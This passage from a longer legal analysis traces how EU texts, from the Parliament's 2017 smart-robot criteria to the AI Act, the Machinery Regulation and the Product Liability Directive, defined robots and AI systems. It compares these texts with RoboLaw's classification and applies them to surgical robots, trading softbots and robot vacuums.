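Two weeks earlier, FAI had used robot vacuums as an example of what a careless definition might include by accident. Whether including them is a mistake depends on the rule's purpose. Bertolini told the Parliament in 2014 that an automated vacuum cleaner seemed "quite unproblematic". That is reasonable for liability, since a vacuum is unlikely to hurt anyone badly. But a regulator worried about foreign access to cameras in people's homes has good reason to include it.

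## How later EU texts defined robots and AI systems

In 2014 Bertolini told the European Parliament that no all-encompassing definition of "robot" was possible. In its resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, the Parliament called for "a generally accepted definition of robot and AI" that is flexible and does not hinder innovation. The EU never enacted a definition of "robot". Its lawmakers defined "AI system" instead, and left robots to be regulated under the laws on machinery, medical devices and other products.

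### The Parliament's "smart robot"

The resolution was not binding. The Parliament can request a law, but the Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to propose one. The Parliament therefore listed five characteristics of a "smart robot" for the Commission to consider when drafting definitions:

1. It acquires autonomy through sensors, or by exchanging data with its environment, and analyses the data.
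2. It learns from experience and interaction.
3. It has "at least a minor physical support".
4. It adapts its behaviour to its environment.
5. It is not alive in the biological sense.

The resolution marks only learning as optional. Its annex gives a slightly different list, in which learning is not optional and the condition about life is omitted. The annex also replaces the requirement for a minimum body with "the form of the robot's physical support", which is better suited to classifying robots than to testing whether something is one.

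The Parliament wanted a definition that set the scope of the rules because it also proposed an EU register of advanced robots and asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, both for "specific categories" of robot. The requirement that a robot not be biologically alive would have kept people with artificial limbs off the register, although their prostheses might have been included.

The resolution defines autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence. RoboLaw's scale measured only human control. The Parliament added decision-making and made the degree of autonomy depend on how sophisticated the robot's interaction with its environment is. Totaro objects that this definition does not specify when a machine "takes decisions" or where human control ends. Many production-line machines also sense, decide and act,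 though they only follow fixed if-then rules.

Bertolini welcomed the resolution in a position paper, published by Robohub as *The legal issues of robotics* (2017), but wanted a definition that included software and AI without a body. He argued that whether a robot must have a body is legally irrelevant, and that a narrow definition would start disputes over the word "robot" as soon as a regulation took effect. The Parliament's list required a smart robot to have a body, but Bertolini thought this feature should instead distinguish one sub-class of robots from another.

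The resolution's concerns support Bertolini's objection to requiring a physical support. One recital says that ordinary contract rules do not work for machines that choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, all of which software does without a body. The resolution also suggests that the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons". Bertolini saw this status as a practical device, like the legal personality of companies, and thought it would be most useful for AI without a body. If the computer that runs a program counted as "at least a minor physical support", the requirement would not exclude any software.

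*European Parliament's motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy* (Heney, 2017) reports that EUnited Robotics, which represents robot makers, wanted people to stop applying "robot" to AI and software. It also objected that the resolution grouped self-driving cars, medical devices and toys together. Bertolini wanted a broader definition of "robot" than the industry did, but he too thought that such different machines needed different rules.

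The lawyers García Molyneux and Oyarzabal (2018), in *What Is a Robot (Under EU Law)?*, write that the resolution was based on RoboLaw's reports and that the Parliament based its list of robot characteristics on the project's five dimensions. The list matches those dimensions poorly. Both include autonomy and nature, but the Parliament's list omits use, mentions interaction only as a way of learning, and treats the environment only as something to adapt to. The studies cited at the head of the resolution include one on cyber-physical systems (machines that combine software with physical parts), but none by RoboLaw.

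According to Robohub's *Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School brings together researchers and experts in robotics*, Mady Delvaux-Stehres, the member who led the Parliament's work on the resolution, presented the draft at a summer school that taught the RoboLaw approach. The draft had already been written by then, so her presentation doesn't show where its criteria came from.

### From "robot" to "AI system"

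According to García Molyneux and Oyarzabal, the Commission replied that it would first decide whether new definitions were necessary. It then changed what the law would cover, which Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, describes as a reversal. The Parliament had wanted binding rules on liability and voluntary ethical guidelines for everything else. The new Commission, which took office in December 2019, gave priority to binding duties for companies to meet before selling a system, and left liability for later.

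The new vocabulary came partly from 52 experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2018 to write ethical guidelines. In 2019 they described AI systems as software, possibly with hardware, that people design to pursue a complex goal. The system collects data about its environment, interprets the data and decides on the best action to take in the physical or digital world. They also listed robotics as a branch of AI. The guidelines were voluntary, so the definition had no direct legal effect.

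Bertolini criticised it in the European Parliament's 2020 study *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, which has the same title as the 2025 study. He argued that a law based on the words "best action" would cover a harmless chess program but miss a system that chose badly, even though the second is more likely to cause harm. His point about chess is sound, but the other objection depends on reading "best" as a measure of success, and a drafter could avoid it by referring to what the system is designed to do.

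The 2020 study compared fourteen official definitions of AI and concluded that lawmakers should stop seeking a general one and regulate each class of application separately. It cites Bertolini's 2013 article and the 2014 Parliament paper for this approach. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee thus received the RoboLaw argument a second time, now applied to AI. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a general law on AI.

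### The AI Act's definition

Article 3(1) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, decides what the law covers. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 divide the definition into seven elements:

1. *The system is machine-based.* It runs on hardware and software. As Conclusion's *A closer look at the EU AI Act* points out, the guidelines even include biological systems that can compute. The Parliament's condition about life would have excluded those.
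2. *Its designers meant it to operate with some autonomy.* The level can vary, but a system that needs full manual control does not qualify.
3. *It may adapt after deployment.* "May" makes this optional, as learning was in the main list of 2017.
4. *It has objectives.* These can be explicit, or implicit in its behaviour or training data.
5. *It infers from its input how to generate outputs.* It can do this with machine learning, or by reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded.
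6. *Its outputs include such things as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.*
7. *Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.*

Most of these elements exclude few programs, because almost any program runs on a machine, has an objective and produces an output that affects something. Autonomy and inference account for most of what the definition excludes, and inference is the harder of the two to apply.

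The guidelines exclude four groups of systems because of their limited capacity for inference: tools that only speed up established mathematical optimisation, basic data processing such as an ordinary spreadsheet, programs based on classical heuristics, and simple statistical predictions such as using an average as a forecast. The third group includes a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula, so the guidelines exclude Bertolini's harmless case. The boundary is still awkward because the guidelines count an old-fashioned medical expert system, built from doctors' knowledge, as AI, though people wrote its rules just as they wrote the chess program's formula. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

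The AI Act's definition draws more on the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, than on that of the Commission's experts. The OECD's 2019 definition, which the 2020 study reproduces, already referred to a "machine-based system", "varying levels of autonomy" and predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. According to a recital in the Act, its definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The recital is documentary evidence of the OECD's influence, and no comparable passage indicates that RoboLaw influenced the definition.

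The Act's rules vary among the systems that meet its definition. It bans some practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires others to be transparent and leaves most of the rest alone. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment, or because it is part of a product that needs an independent safety check.

The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, it postponed these duties by 16 months for listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for products, to 2 August 2028. Its main changes concern timing, banned practices and overlaps with other laws, not the definition of an AI system.

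### Robots as machinery and as products

As Mahler (2024) explains in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers many robots without using the word "robot". It defines "machinery" as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application and driven by something other than direct human or animal effort. The definition serves product safety, since manufacturers must assess a machine's risks before they sell it. Mahler compares it with the current ISO standard, which requires a robot to be programmed and to have a degree of autonomy. Machinery needs neither, so the category normally includes robots in the ISO sense along with many machines that are not robots.

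Autonomy instead affects the duties the regulation imposes, which include special requirements for mobile machines that work autonomously and for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". This is close to what Bertolini recommended in 2017, a wide category subdivided by autonomy. The regulation's long list of exclusions includes weapons, seagoing vessels, certain vehicles and household appliances.

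The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Section A of an annex to the AI Act lists products whose AI components can come under the Act's high-risk duties as well as under their own safety law. Machinery was on that list until the Omnibus moved it to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery, so in principle a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the Act. A factory robot that learns still meets the definition of an AI system, but machinery law now sets its safety requirements.

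The Product Liability Directive of 2024 sets out when a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product. Bertolini's 2025 study notes that the 1985 directive did not directly include software in its definition of a product. The 2024 directive covers movable goods and expressly includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. The Omnibus did not change the 2024 directive. It amends only the AI Act and the regulations on civil aviation and machinery, as shown by its full title in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

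### The texts compared with RoboLaw

The table shows which of RoboLaw's five dimensions each text uses to decide what falls within its category.

| Text and category | Use | Environment | Nature | Human-robot interaction | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 resolution: smart robot | No | No, though the robot must adapt to it | Yes: has a physical support and is not alive | No | Yes |
| 2019 expert group: AI system | No | No: physical or digital | Slightly: software, with or without hardware | No | Implied, since the system chooses actions |
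| AI Act: AI system | No | No: physical or virtual | Slightly: machine-based | No | Yes, at least some |
| Machinery Regulation: machinery | Only in exclusions | Only in exclusions | Yes: powered, with a moving part | No | No |
| Product Liability Directive: product | No | No | Yes: movable goods, electricity, software | No | No |

RoboLaw based its case studies on how robots are used, but none of the five basic definitions depends on use. Use becomes relevant at the next level, in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses and the Machinery Regulation's exclusions.

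The table has no column for inference, the AI Act's most important condition, because none of RoboLaw's five dimensions covers whether a robot's behaviour comes from fixed instructions or from a model trained on data. Two robots can therefore have identical entries on all five dimensions even though only one meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

### Three devices under the later texts

A tele-operated *surgical robot* such as the da Vinci would probably not be a smart robot under the 2017 criteria, because it neither acquires autonomy nor adapts its behaviour. It is also outside the AI Act because it is under full manual control. A surgical robot that cuts along a path fixed before the operation is more independent, but if it only executes rules that engineers wrote, it does not infer anything and is probably outside the Act too. If the manufacturer adds software trained to recognise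 tissue, that software is an AI system and will usually be high-risk because of the safety checks on medical devices.

All these versions have powered moving parts and so meet the definition of machinery, though their safety rules come mainly from medical device law. All are products under the liability directive, whether or not they contain AI.

A *softbot* that trades shares is a robot for RoboLaw but not a smart robot, unless the computer it runs on counts as its physical support. It is not machinery. Under the AI Act, it is an AI system if it has learned from past prices to predict the next movement, but not if it follows a fixed rule, such as selling whenever a price falls by five per cent. Commercial trading software is a product under the new liability directive. But the directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss, so an investor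 whose softbot made bad trades would need another legal basis for a claim.

A robot vacuum cleaner that maps rooms and steers around obstacles fits the 2017 criteria fairly well. If it uses a trained model to recognise shoes and cables, it is also an AI system. A simpler vacuum that turns whenever it bumps into something is probably not one, although both clean without supervision and have the same entries in RoboLaw's classification. Both have motors and moving parts, but the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A similar robot built to clean supermarkets would be machinery because it is not intended for household use.

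Almost every AI system is a robot by Bertolini's loose description, which also covers tele-operated and rule-following machines. RoboLaw's category therefore includes almost everything in the AI Act's, along with machines that the Act's definition leaves out, such as the da Vinci surgical robot.

### Whether the outcome supports RoboLaw

In one respect, the EU did what RoboLaw recommended and adopted no general law of robots. Lintvedt and Sandvik (2025), in *Robots*, find no comprehensive legal definition and describe the rules as fragmented across privacy, product safety, liability and other fields. Mahler, too, describes the response to the Parliament's request as piecemeal. The lack of a general law is weak evidence that RoboLaw was right, because the Commission could have dropped the idea for other reasons. Bertolini himself says that the Commission's priorities changed in 2019.

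The AI Act is harder to reconcile with the project's argument. Its single definition covers hiring software, chatbots and the control systems of robots. The 2020 study had advised the Parliament to reject a general regulation of this kind, predicting that it would be incomplete and ineffective. By 2025 Bertolini was more accommodating. He proposed a liability regime for high-risk AI systems and suggested that it could use the Act's terms for the companies involved, to keep EU law consistent.

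The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the AI Act's definition only determines which systems the Act can regulate. The duties depend largely on how a system is used, as RoboLaw proposed. However, the Act shows that lawmakers can adopt a broad definition without imposing one set of rules on everything it covers. Bertolini tended to overlook this possibility when arguing against general definitions.

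For robots, the law has since moved closer to RoboLaw's method. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lawmakers moved machinery to Section B because applying both laws together might lead to overlaps. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, adds that the Commission can now limit the AI Act in other product sectors that have their own rules for AI. Medical devices are still in Section A, so the Commission could limit the Act for surgical robots too. But the lawmakers were trying to spare manufacturers duplicate duties, and did not conclude that the general definition had failed. Bertolini's prediction that such a law would be ineffective cannot be tested until the high-risk duties apply.
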